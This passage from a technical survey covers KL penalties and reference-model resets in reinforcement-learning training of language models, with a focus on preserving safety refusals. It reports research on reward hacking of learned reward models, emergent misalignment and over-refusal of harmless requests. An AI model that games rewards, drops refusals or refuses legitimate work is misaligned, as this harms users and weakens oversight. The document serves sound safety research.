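The logged loss doesn't reliably show whether this has happened. GRPO's advantages sum to zero within each group, so with one update per batch, the reward term of the loss is zero even when its gradient is large. The logged loss then consists entirely of the KL penalty, even if the penalty has little effect on training. Comparing the sizes of the reward and KL gradients is more reliable.

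### DeepSeek's moving reference

*DeepSeek-R1* gives a fixed schedule, with β = 0.001 and a new reference model every 400 steps. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps and therefore used 26 references. DeepSeek sampled 8,192 responses at a time and trained on them for 16 steps, so each reference lasted 25 rounds of sampling. The first reinforcement learning stage of the final R1 model used the same β and schedule.

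Resetting the reference model weakens DAPO's argument for removing the KL penalty, which was that a reasoning model diverges from its initial version anyway. In R1-Zero, the penalty measured distance from the initial model for only the first 400 steps, less than 4% of the run. DAPO compared its scores with those of a smaller DeepSeek model, trained from Qwen2.5-32B, but DeepSeek's main recipe had already loosened the restriction DAPO objected to. The open groups' ablations mostly used a frozen reference, as *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* did in both of its stages, so they tested a stricter penalty than R1-Zero's.

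### Nvidia's prolonged runs

Nvidia introduced resets in ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) to stop the KL term from dominating. In the follow-up, *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 136,000 problems in maths, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They set β to 0.0001, a tenth of DeepSeek's value, and used DAPO's separate clipping limits, with the upper one raised to 0.4. Training took about 16,000 GPU-hours, or roughly three weeks on 32 H100s.

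They didn't reset on a schedule. They watched a validation set and stepped in when the scores fell or levelled off, often changing other settings at the same time:

| Run | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four kinds of task, responses limited to about 8,000 tokens | Scores rose, then became unstable and fell |
| 2 | Hard reset, same settings | Scores rose again |
| 3 | Instruction-following data added | Training continued until responses suddenly grew longer, mostly because the model repeated its answers and failed to stop |
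| 4 and 5 | Penalty for responses that didn't end properly | Responses became a little shorter, and gains levelled off |
| 6 and 7 | 32 responses per question instead of 16, two hard resets | Scores and response length both rose |
| 8 | Limit raised to 16,000 tokens, back to 16 responses | Small gains on hard maths, larger ones elsewhere |

The final model scored an average of 14.7% higher than the starting model on maths, 13.9% on programming, 25.1% on science, 18.1% on instruction following and 54.8% on logic puzzles. The puzzle figure overstates the gain in reasoning because training also corrected a formatting error. The starting model often put its answers in the wrong kind of brackets and lost marks even on easy arithmetic.

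Run 2 comes closest to testing the reset. When Nvidia extended Run 1 without a reset, the score on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply. After a hard reset with the same settings, validation scores kept improving. But a hard reset changes both the reference model and the optimizer. *Scaling Up RL* reports no run that reinitialized only the optimizer or set β to 0 at the same point, so we can't tell how much of the recovery came from changing the reference model.

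A separate ablation supports keeping some penalty. With plain GRPO and β = 0, the model's entropy, a measure of how varied its token choices are, fell sharply early in training and stayed low. Setting β to 0.0001 reduced this collapse, as did DAPO's higher clipping limit, and Nvidia used both. *Scaling Up RL* says that DAPO's argument against the penalty often holds for base models, but that a penalty still helps a model that can already write coherent reasoning. Safety-tuned models usually can, but none of Nvidia's benchmarks tested safety.

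### What repeated resets do to the anchor

Suppose each stage runs until the policy reaches its optimum. The first stage multiplies the reference's probability for each response by exp(reward/β), the second stage multiplies the result by the same factor again, and so on. After $k$ stages,

$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{k-1}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,k\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

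where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model. The last expression is also the optimum of a single stage with a penalty of β/k. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give this derivation. If β changes between stages, the values of 1/β add up, so a stage at 1 followed by a stage at 0.5 equals one stage at 1/3.

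The earlier example had a reference that answers correctly with probability 0.12. With β = 1, three stages give:

| Stages completed | Probability of a correct answer | KL from that stage's reference | KL from the original model | Single-stage β with the same result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 1.01 | 0.33 |

The third column is what a normal training log would show at the end of each stage. It never rises above 0.12 nats, although the policy ends up 1.01 nats from the original checkpoint. Even the sum of the three logged figures is only 0.31 nats. Anyone auditing a run with resets needs a separate measurement against the original checkpoint.

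By the same formula, R1-Zero's 26 stages at β = 0.001 would be equivalent to one stage at β of about 0.00004. The stages can't have come close to their optima, because the optimal policy at β = 0.001 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1,000). The formula therefore shows how weak the KL penalty became in principle, but the actual distance depended on how far the policy could move in each stage's 400 steps.

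### Resets compared with a weaker penalty

If the formula described real training, a developer could skip the resets and use a smaller β. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. A large reward model stood in for human judgment, and they trained a smaller reward model on its preferences for the policy to optimize. This let them measure both the reward the policy was chasing and the reward they wanted. They replaced the reference every 200 steps and compared the policy's summaries with reference summaries:

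| Model | Win rate, fixed reference | Win rate, resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

On Pythia 1B, no fixed β worked as well as resetting the reference model. In one comparison, a run at β = 0.3 with resets and a run at β = 0.06 without them scored similarly on the small reward model after 1,200 steps, roughly as the formula predicts, but the run with resets scored much higher on the large reward model. Lowering β to β/k at each stage while keeping the original reference worked better than a constant β, but not as well as resetting the reference.

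Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the path that training takes. A learned reward tends to be wrong at sharp peaks, where a small change in the response changes the score a lot. Within each stage, the gradient shrank after the reward had levelled off, and the small reward model became more accurate on the policy's current responses. The next stage started there, and the penalty kept the policy nearby. Ackermann and colleagues therefore recommend training past the plateau before resetting the reference model. Stages of 400 steps worked better than stages of 200 but required too much computation.

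Resets helped less consistently on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. They raised the win rate from 16.9% to 17.4% for a 0.5-billion-parameter model, but lowered it from 27.6% to 27.1% at 1.5 billion and from 52.8% to 49.2% at 3 billion. Resetting the reference in DPO, which has no reward model to exploit, changed the summary win rates by less than 2 points either way. The maths experiments didn't include resets, so these results are stronger evidence about learned rewards than about answer checkers.

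Zhang et al. work on maths and move the reference more freely. Their method, Regularized Policy Gradient, penalizes divergence from a recent copy of the policy. It replaces that copy after a set number of steps or when the average KL per token passes a target. The copy also generates the training responses, so they can save its token probabilities during sampling instead of keeping a second model in memory. This removes a common reason for dropping the penalty.

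It is less clear that the moving reference improved their scores. In an ablation on Qwen3-4B, β = 0.0001 did better than β = 0.001. They then turned off the reference updates and reported that performance recovered, with longer responses and much lower entropy. The gains over DAPO may come more from the method's other changes. Because the reference is updated so often, the penalty also works much like clipping, limiting how far the model moves at each step but not how far it drifts in total.

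### A theory of when resets help

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, give a mathematical reason for resets. They measure how easily a model can find the best responses by its coverage, which is the average number of samples needed to see an optimal response. To calculate it, they divide one by the probability of an optimal response to each prompt, then average over prompts. Lower coverage is better, and a model with a probability of 0.12 on every prompt has a coverage of 8.3.

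Their first result is that ordinary policy-gradient training can ruin coverage while the reward is still rising. As an invented example, suppose the best response has probability 0.2 and reward 1, a decent one has probability 0.6 and reward 0.9, and the rest of the probability is spread thinly over many responses with reward 0. The average reward is 0.74. In a simple policy with one adjustable score per response, each step raises a score in proportion to the response's probability times its reward above the average. That is 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.052 for the best response and 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.096 for the decent one. After the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, the best response is less likely than it was before the step.

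Huang and colleagues construct a case with a single prompt and a starting coverage of at most 6 in which training makes the best response exponentially rare, then needs exponentially many steps to recover. A KL penalty towards the starting model doesn't fix this at any strength, because a penalty weak enough to allow a near-optimal policy also allows the collapse.

This is a worst case, and it applies more to partial rewards than to a checker that only marks answers right or wrong. With one prompt and a reward of 0 or 1, the average reward is the probability of a correct answer, so coverage can't get worse while the reward rises. With rewards for format or for the share of tests passed, it can. Training on many prompts at once might also allow this, since the average can improve while some prompts get worse.

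Their main guarantee covers training with resets. Let $C$ be the starting model's coverage and $T$ the number of stages. If every stage ends close enough to its own optimum, the final policy's average reward falls short of the maximum by at most

$$\frac{\beta \log(2C)}{T}$$

and on most prompts, every policy along the way produces an optimal response at least half as often as the starting model did. With $C = 8.3$, β = 1 and 30 stages, the shortfall is at most 0.09. The penalty can stay strong, which keeps each stage easy to solve, and the resets supply the progress. This matches Ackermann and colleagues' tuning on Pythia 1B, where they searched values of β from 0.2 to 0.4 with resets and from 0.03 to 0.08 without them.

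In the 30-stage example, the condition requires each policy to end within a millionth of a nat of its stage's optimum, which no practical run could confirm. Huang and colleagues also prove that versions of PPO and GRPO can meet the condition in a reasonable number of steps, but only when a simplified policy adjusts weights on frozen features and the reward is linear in those features. They treat each response as a single unit and acknowledge that real networks, which generate text token by token, may behave differently.

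For safety, the larger limitation is that "optimal" means optimal under the training reward, so the guarantee protects refusals only if the training prompts include harmful requests and the reward favours refusing them.

Updating the reference model during training may be more common than discussions of the KL penalty suggest. Huang and colleagues point out that the Chinese company Moonshot AI also updated the reference while training Kimi K1.5 and K2, where the reference appears in a squared-error loss with no separate KL term.

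### What the penalty protects after a reset

In the exact formula, resets do no special harm to refusals, because two responses with equal reward keep the relative probabilities they had in the original model, however many stages follow. The harm comes when real training departs from the formula. Noise, an unfinished stage or spillover from maths training can all weaken refusals slightly, and a reset makes the weakened model the new reference.

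Suppose the original model refuses a certain request with probability 0.99, and after one stage of training the policy refuses it with probability 0.90. Suppose also that the request is in the training batch and the reward is the same whether or not the policy refuses. With the original model as the reference, the policy's KL divergence is 0.14 nats, and refusing more often would reduce the penalty. Resetting the reference to this policy makes the divergence zero at 0.90, and returning to 0.99 would raise it to 0.07 nats, so the penalty now discourages the policy from returning to its original refusal rate.

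In a maths-only run, the KL penalty restrains changes in refusals only indirectly, through shared weights, and resetting the reference model loosens that restraint. No published study seems to compare refusals with and without resets, so the strength of the restraint is unknown. Yong and Bach's result for Nvidia's Nemotron model can't settle this, because it doesn't separate the effect of resets from any effect of DeepSeek's distillation.

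A reset can also preserve an improvement. The second reinforcement learning stage of R1 ran for 1,700 steps and kept most of the first stage's settings, with the safety reward active only in the last 400 steps. If it also kept the schedule of resetting the reference every 400 steps, the reference set at step 1,600 had 300 steps of safety training, while the previous one, from step 1,200, had none. Developers therefore have good reason to reset soon after teaching refusals during a run, and to avoid resetting when a run is eroding them.

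The trigger for a reset matters for the same reason. Zhang et al.'s rule of moving the reference once KL passes a target makes sense for maths, but it replaces the reference exactly when the policy has drifted furthest from it. Nvidia's triggers are also signs of trouble. If the scores have already fallen, the developer should consider copying an earlier checkpoint into both the policy and the reference.

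### Safeguards at a reset

A developer could reduce these risks by testing each snapshot, keeping the original model as a second reference, and capping the total distance from it. No published run appears to have tested these proposals.

Before a snapshot becomes the reference, it should pass the same tests of refusal and over-refusal as a model about to be released. It has to be compared with the original checkpoint, because if each snapshot only had to come within 2 points of the previous one, the model could lose 16 points over eight resets without failing a test. In the earlier example, a paired test that could detect a rise in harmful answers from 10% to 15% needed about 470 requests. Running it at 26 resets would take about 12,000 responses, a small number compared with the more than 5 million R1-Zero trained on. If a snapshot fails, the developer can keep the old reference, return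 to an earlier checkpoint or add safety examples before trying again.

The second proposal is to keep the original model as a fixed reference alongside the moving one, with its own coefficient β₀. The best policy for a stage is then

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \Big[\pi_{\text{current}}(y \mid x)^{\beta}\; \pi_{\text{original}}(y \mid x)^{\beta_0}\; e^{\,r(x,y)}\Big]^{1/(\beta+\beta_0)}$$

which blends the two references in proportion to their coefficients. With β = 1 and β₀ = 0.5, the probability of a correct answer in the running example reaches 0.36 after three stages instead of 0.73. However many resets follow, it never passes 0.50, the result of a single stage at β = 0.5. So β₀ sets a limit that the resets can't remove. It also restores the pull towards lost refusals. If the policy's refusal rate on a request in the batch has fallen from 0.99 to 0.90, the best policy for the next stage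 refuses with probability 0.95.

The fixed penalty also slows learning on maths, so β₀ would normally be much smaller than in this example, or apply only to harmful requests. The penalty also requires a third model in memory during training. LoRA avoids most of this extra memory use, because the original model needs no second copy and the current reference is a saved copy of the added weights.

The third safeguard is a maximum KL divergence from the original model, and the developer refuses any reset that would exceed it. In the running example, a cap of 0.5 nats would allow the second stage's policy, at 0.43, to become the reference, but not the third's, at 1.01. Harmful requests should have a separate, much tighter cap than maths, since a reasoning model has to change how it writes about maths but has little reason to change how it refuses. Harmless rewording also increases the divergence,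 so someone should read a snapshot's responses before rejecting it.

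## Choosing the strength, prompts and tokens of a retained penalty

A developer who keeps the KL penalty has to choose its strength, the formula that estimates it, and the responses, prompts and tokens it covers. For refusals, the choice of prompts probably matters most. In one experiment, a penalty on stored maths problems preserved 46% to 75% of the maths ability that chat training would otherwise have removed, without lowering the chat scores. A developer could try the same penalty on stored harmful requests.

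### Fixed and adaptive β

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Instincts*, tested several values of β during safety training. They had noticed that safety-tuned models are more certain when they refuse than when they give a harmful answer. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, average entropy was 0.48 nats per token in safe responses and 1.16 in harmful ones. Their method, SIRL, uses GRPO to reward low-entropy responses to 15,000 prompts, without safety labels. Training strengthened refusals because the most certain responses were mostly refusals.

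At β = 0.0001, the model resisted 99.7% of jailbreaks but lost 5.6 points on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, and 3.7 points on HumanEval, a programming test. At β = 0.005, it resisted 98.3% and had its best scores on both tests. At β = 0.01, it resisted 93.6%, compared with 84.3% before training.

SIRL's reward favoured refusing, so a weak penalty let training strengthen refusals further, but this does not show that a weak penalty is good for safety in general. In a maths run, the reward does not depend on refusals, much as SIRL's reward did not depend on programming. On that reading, the sweep supports keeping some penalty.

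The sweep also gives some evidence on whether a penalty on one kind of prompt can protect behaviour on another. The training prompts came from a safety dataset, so the penalty was never applied to BBH or HumanEval questions, yet the scores on both depended on β. This could be because the model uses the same weights for all prompts. Over-refusal could also explain part of the drop in scores, since Shen and colleagues saw the model occasionally refuse harmless questions late in training.

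All these values of β were fixed. In some of its 2019 runs, OpenAI adapted β to hold the divergence at a target, which lets the developer choose how far the model moves from the reference instead of how strongly to penalise that movement. But OpenAI set its targets for short texts, and a long chain of thought can differ from the reference by hundreds of nats. A controller that measures divergence on maths would mostly respond to changes in how the model writes solutions.

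For a safety-tuned model, it would make more sense to measure the divergence on harmful requests and raise β when that divergence exceeds the target. But if the penalty covers only maths prompts, a higher β still affects refusals only indirectly. The developer would also need separate requests for testing, because the ones that control β are no longer independent of training.

### Correcting the estimate

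GRPO's usual estimate, $k_3$, gives the wrong gradient when the code uses it as a loss. For each sampled token, the gradient of the reverse KL should multiply $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ by $-\log r$, where $r$ is the reference's probability for the token divided by the policy's. With $k_3$ the multiplier is $1 - r$. A positive multiplier lowers the token's probability and a negative one raises it. The two nearly agree when the models are close, but not otherwise, as these invented cases show:

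| Case | Policy | Reference | Correct multiplier | Multiplier with $k_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small change | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| The policy now often opens with "Sure" | 0.5 | 0.001 | 6.2 | 1.0 |
| The policy has nearly stopped opening with "I cannot" | 0.01 | 0.9 | −4.5 | −89 |

So $k_3$ opposes the new "Sure" only about a sixth as strongly as it should. When the policy samples the rare refusal, $k_3$ raises its probability 20 times too strongly, which makes training noisy. This might sometimes help to restore a refusal, but only if the batch contains harmful requests and the policy still occasionally refuses.

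In *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, Liu and colleagues recommend a different formula for the loss, $k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log r)^2$. On fresh samples its multiplier is exactly $-\log r$, the same as for $k_1$ in the reward. In their test on a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model at β = 0.5, the policy stayed closer to the reference with $k_2$ than with $k_3$, and its rewards varied less. They report that Nvidia's ProRL also used $k_2$.

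Stale samples cause another error. If training takes several steps per batch, an older version of the policy wrote the responses. GRPO corrects its reward term for this with the ratio $\rho$, but Zhang et al. point out that it leaves the KL term uncorrected. They and *DeepSeek-V3.2* multiply the estimate by the same ratio:

$$\rho_{i,t}\,(r - 1 - \log r)$$

This also corrects the gradient on fresh samples. For these samples, $\rho$ equals 1 but still changes with the weights, which adds $k_3$ to the multiplier. The total is $(1 - r) + (r - 1 - \log r) = -\log r$, the correct value. In the "I cannot" case, the total is −89 + 84.5 = −4.5.

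The correction is exact only for the KL at each token, given the text before it. Shah and colleagues note that correcting the KL over a whole response requires multiplying all the token ratios, and the product is very noisy for long responses. If each of 10,000 tokens has become 0.1% more likely since sampling, the product is about 22,000.

A developer who switches to a corrected estimate should tune β again, because the same β now has a different effect.

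### Penalizing changes among correct answers only

An ordinary KL penalty also discourages the policy from becoming more accurate. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by researchers at the Chinese company Meituan and Nanyang Technological University, separates that effect from the rest. Suppose the reference answers a prompt correctly with probability $q$ and the policy with probability $z$. The forward KL then has three parts:

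$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, z) + q\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}^{+} \,\|\, \pi_\theta^{+}) + (1-q)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}^{-} \,\|\, \pi_\theta^{-})$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, z)$ compares the two success rates, $\pi^{+}$ is the distribution among correct answers, and $\pi^{-}$ is the distribution among wrong ones. If accuracy rises from 0.12 to 0.73 and nothing else changes, the improvement alone gives a forward KL of 0.82 nats.

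Correctness-Conditioned KL (CoKL) keeps only the middle part, without the factor $q$. It penalizes a policy that drops geometric solutions in favour of algebraic ones, but not a policy that gives correct answers of both kinds more often.

The paper proves that with an ordinary KL penalty in either direction, the best policy is never perfectly accurate unless the reference already is. With CoKL it can be. For the forward KL, the best accuracy is

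$$\frac{1-\beta+\sqrt{(\beta-1)^2+4\beta q}}{2}$$

With $q = 0.12$, this gives 0.35 at β = 1, 0.91 at β = 0.1 and 0.999 at β = 0.001. The reverse KL gave 0.27 at β = 1 and 0.9997 at β = 0.1 in the earlier example, so either direction of the KL lowers accuracy very little at the strengths common in reasoning training. The lower maths scores in the open groups' ablations probably come more from the penalty on how the model writes, and CoKL keeps that penalty for correct answers.

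The researchers tested retention by training Qwen3 models on maths and then on general chat. Before the chat stage, they sampled eight responses to each of 512 maths problems from the maths-trained model and kept the problems with at least one correct response. During the chat stage, they applied the penalty only to these problems. CoKL's loss raises the probability of the stored correct answers and lowers that of the policy's own correct answers, which moves the policy's mix of correct answers back towards the reference's. If the policy gets a problem wrong in all eight attempts, the loss only raises the probability of the stored correct answers.

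In the table, 100 for maths means the model kept all its maths ability, and 0 means it lost as much as the run without a penalty. For chat, 100 means it improved as much as that run.

| Penalty on the stored problems | Maths / chat, 0.6B | Maths / chat, 1.7B | Maths / chat, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| Reverse KL | 68 / 85 | 26 / 102 | −340 / 78 |
| Forward KL | 71 / 93 | 73 / 98 | 45 / 102 |
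| CoKL | 72 / 101 | 75 / 101 | 46 / 104 |

Forward KL on the old problems accounts for most of the maths retention. Restricting it to correct answers added at most about 2 points for maths, although it also helped chat. So the choice of prompts and KL direction seems to have mattered more for retention than the new decomposition.

On the 4-billion-parameter model, the reverse KL penalty surprisingly did worse than no penalty. The researchers had chosen each method's coefficient on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, so β = 0.001 may have been wrong for the larger one. The normalized scale also exaggerates the damage. The score on the MATH-500 test was −685, and since accuracy can't fall below zero, the run without a penalty can have lost at most 13 points there.

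CoKL is a poor fit for refusals as it stands. If a "correct" response to a harmful request is a refusal, CoKL preserves the mixture of refusals but not how often the model refuses. The refusal rate could fall from 0.99 to 0.50 without adding to the penalty. The upward push is triggered when eight samples contain no refusal, and even at a rate of 0.50 the chance of that is only 0.4%. $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, z)$ is the more useful part for refusals because it covers the refusal rate and ignores harmless rewording. Measuring it requires a judge that recognizes refusals, and a developer who has such a judge could also simply reward refusals.

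### Penalties on harmless prompts

Safety training is meant to change how the model responds to harmful requests while keeping its other behaviour. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies the KL penalty only to harmless prompts.

GRPO can struggle with harmful requests because, on difficult ones, all eight responses in a group may be unsafe. They then earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the reward gives the policy no signal to improve. If the model responds safely 5% of the time, this happens in 66% of groups. Only the KL penalty and any bonus for variety remain in the loss, and the penalty holds the policy close to a reference model that also answers unsafely.

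Their method, Beacon, adds supervised training on a safe response to each harmful prompt. For harmless prompts, it rewards helpfulness and honesty as well as safety, and penalizes divergence from the model as it was before safety training. For Qwen3-8B, harmful responses on HarmBench fell from 35.1% to 4.0%, compared with 27.7% after plain GRPO. An ablation shows what the penalty contributed:

| Version of Beacon | Harmless requests refused (XSTest) | Average reasoning score |
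|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1.2% | 80.6 |
| Without the KL penalty | 6.6% | 79.9 |
| Without the KL penalty or the reward for helpfulness | 14.4% | 78.9 |

The penalty cut over-refusal by more than four-fifths and may have helped reasoning slightly. Its effect on harmful responses is unclear because the safety averages in the ablation are inconsistent. The version with 14.4% over-refusal has an average error of 2.4% in the ablation. But over-refusal is one of the four tests in the paper's main average, so that rate alone would contribute 3.6 points.

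Several other safety methods make the same division between harmful and harmless prompts. *HARC* (2026) anchors the model to its original predictions on harmless prompts, and weights that term most heavily because it found that capability was the easiest thing to damage. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) trains refusals on harmful prompts and uses KL on harmless ones, partly to avoid excessive refusals. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trains on refusals of harmful prompts with an ordinary supervised loss, and uses forward KL to a frozen reference on harmless prompts.

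### The reverse arrangement for maths training

All these methods put the penalty on prompts where the original behaviour was already good. When a developer trains a safety-tuned model on maths, those prompts include harmful requests. The equivalent objective would use the usual reward on maths prompts, with no KL penalty there, and subtract

$$\beta_h \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{harmful}} \; \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

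where the reference is the safety-tuned model and $\beta_h$ is a separate coefficient. The forward KL suits this purpose because it uses the reference's own refusals. The penalty therefore still works when the policy has stopped refusing and would no longer sample a refusal itself.

This would take little extra compute. Processing 64 stored refusals of 300 tokens each adds about 19,000 tokens to a training step, which is under 1% of the 2.6 million tokens in a step with 512 maths responses of 5,000 tokens each. The developer can also compute the reference model's token probabilities for the stored refusals once, before training, so the reference model does not need to stay in memory.

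The most similar safety studies use supervised fine-tuning. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) minimizes this same forward KL on a set of alignment prompts while the model learns a new task. It argues that training on a refusal's text teaches only which tokens to write, while the aligned model's full distribution also contains information about the alternatives. *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025) has a safety-trained teacher supply refusals as probabilities over tokens, and also uses the teacher to filter harmful prompts out of the training data. The CoKL experiments are the most similar work in reinforcement learning, although the skill they protected was maths. Together, these studies make the idea plausible for maths RLVR, but none of them tests it on refusals in that setting.

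If the safety-tuned model refuses immediately but the maths run teaches the policy to reason first, stored refusals would protect the immediate refusal but not one that should follow 1,000 tokens of reasoning. In Yong and Bach's experiments, models generated reasons to comply during this reasoning, and then complied. One remedy would be to store chains of thought that end in a refusal. The starting model could write these if it already reasons, or they could be generated and filtered as in THINKSAFE. Another remedy would be to apply the penalty only to the final answer, much as the AISI runs penalized only the code.

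The stored set also needs harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, or the policy may learn to refuse both. *Safety for Whom?* suggests a good way to choose them, with pairs of prompts that share a topic and differ only in what the user wants to do.

### Relaxing some tokens and protecting others

The penalty can also vary from token to token. In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) trained an 85-million-parameter GPT-2 to add numbers of up to 7 digits, then used reinforcement learning to teach it 8-digit sums. Success depended almost entirely on a few critical tokens, where the model had to handle the extra digit. The original model was unusually uncertain at these tokens, and a mistake there always led to a wrong answer.

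They multiplied the penalty at each token by a measure of the reference's certainty,

$$\left(\frac{H_{\max} - H}{H_{\max}}\right)^{c}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the reference's next-token distribution, $H_{\max}$ is its largest possible value and $c$ is a setting. The penalty stays strong where the reference is sure and weakens where it is not. The model learned 8-digit sums much better this way than with an ordinary penalty, under which the probabilities at the critical tokens often slipped back to their original values. Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge that a small model doing addition is a very limited test.

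The weighting could suit refusals, since a safety-tuned model's entropy is usually low when it refuses. With the entropies that Shen and colleagues measured for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and $c = 10$, the weight would be about 0.66 in an average safe response and 0.35 in an average harmful one. But the weighting would also relax the penalty on borderline requests, where the reference model's entropy is higher and its refusals are probably easiest to lose.

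A developer could instead strengthen the penalty on the first few tokens of a response, where safety training has most of its effect. Qi and colleagues, who found this pattern, also proposed a fine-tuning objective that restrains early tokens most. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that, across five models that write code, fine-tuning on harmful examples reduced the probability of a refusal opening from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07. With the paper's defence, SAFEHOLD, the probability after fine-tuning was 0.34–0.77. These results show that training can preserve much of the probability of a refusal opening even on harmful data, but they don't show how well an early-token KL penalty would do so.

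Relaxing the penalty on critical tokens can conflict with keeping it strong on early tokens in maths prompts. The DAPO model that the Qwen team studied had changed most near the start of its responses, so a strong early penalty on maths prompts might block useful learning. On harmful requests, there is little reason for the opening to change. It therefore makes sense to apply the strong early penalty only on harmful requests and, in a reasoning model, to extend it to the first tokens of the final answer.

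### KL against broad misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested whether a KL penalty prevents it. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four sets of subtly harmful answers and computed the penalty on the same data. They also tried mixing in 5% harmless data, choosing examples to which deliberately misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did.

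| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers to general questions: no defence / KL / selected data | Misaligned answers in the trained subject: no defence / KL / selected data |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% / 0.4% / 0.3% | 51.6% / 25.7% / 52.8% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% / 2.2% / 0.8% | 22.7% / 8.7% / 21.7% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% / 1.6% / 1.5% | 51.7% / 35.8% / 52.4% |
| Security advice | 26.3% / 2.0% / 1.3% | 16.8% / 6.6% / 18.2% |

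The penalty cut broad misalignment by 90% to 92%, although it was never applied to the general questions. It cut the narrow behaviour by only 31% to 62%, so the model learning less doesn't fully explain the broad effect. This result and the SIRL sweep are the best evidence that a penalty on the training prompts can protect behaviour on other prompts. But the training pushed directly towards harm, unlike maths RLVR, and each figure comes from a single run.

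The penalty also blocked some harmless learning. Kaczér and colleagues invented an algebra task that swaps the meanings of operators such as + and −. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model scored 30% to 38% on the swapped versions, compared with 0% or 1% with the penalty. The penalty did not hurt performance on questions in Faroese, a language the model had probably seen little of.

They also ran GRPO on school maths problems with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7% at β = 0 and to 87.7% at β = 0.1, a hundred times the value in *DeepSeek-R1*. Alternating the GRPO batches with supervised batches of general instruction data, in a ratio of 20%, gave 93.7%. With 100 test problems and three seeds, these differences could be partly due to chance. The experiment measured only maths accuracy, so it shows how much the penalty reduces the gain from reinforcement learning but not how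 much it benefits safety.

Kaczér and colleagues also cite a finding by Soligo and colleagues that a little further training without the penalty brings the misalignment back. A developer who relies on a penalty should therefore keep it until the end of training, including any short final stage. Kaczér and colleagues prefer the selected data, which allowed more learning. They removed refusals from that data because refusals made the model's general answers less coherent, so a developer who wants to protect refusals would have to put some back and check whether the answers become less coherent.

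### The options compared

A developer can combine most of these options, and several cost little enough to try in a short run first.

| Option | What it protects | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fixed β on the training prompts | Behaviour on those prompts; refusals only through shared weights | Usually a few points in maths, plus a reference model in memory | Shen and colleagues and Kaczér and colleagues found wider protection, but not in maths training |
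| β adjusted to a target divergence | The same behaviour, at a chosen distance | A target that is hard to set for long reasoning | OpenAI's 2019 runs on short texts |
| Corrected KL estimate | Nothing extra; it makes β act as intended | A small code change and new tuning of β | Derivations by Zhang et al. and Liu and colleagues, with maths experiments |
| CoKL on stored problems | The mixture of correct answers, but not the refusal rate | A checker, stored answers and extra sampling | Kept 46% to 75% of the maths ability at risk in three small models |
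| KL on harmless prompts during safety training | Helpfulness and reasoning | A reference model and prompts labelled as harmful or harmless | Over-refusal of 1.2% instead of 6.6% in the ablation by Chen and colleagues |
| KL on harmful requests during maths training | Refusals directly | Stored refusals, with a risk of over-refusal | Indirect, from supervised methods and the CoKL experiments |
| KL weighted by the reference's certainty | Confident behaviour, including most refusals if harmful requests are in the batch | Weak protection on borderline requests | Addition with a small GPT-2, by Vassoyan and colleagues |
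| Stronger KL on early tokens of responses to harmful requests | Refusal openings | Little protection later in the response | Mostly from supervised fine-tuning |
| KL on the answer only | The answer, with less pressure on the chain of thought | The reasoning can drift | Half as much unfaithful reasoning as with full KL in the AISI runs |
| Safety data mixed into training | Whatever the added data demonstrate | About 5% more data, plus the work of selecting it | Cut broad misalignment by 92% to 97% in supervised runs by Kaczér and colleagues |
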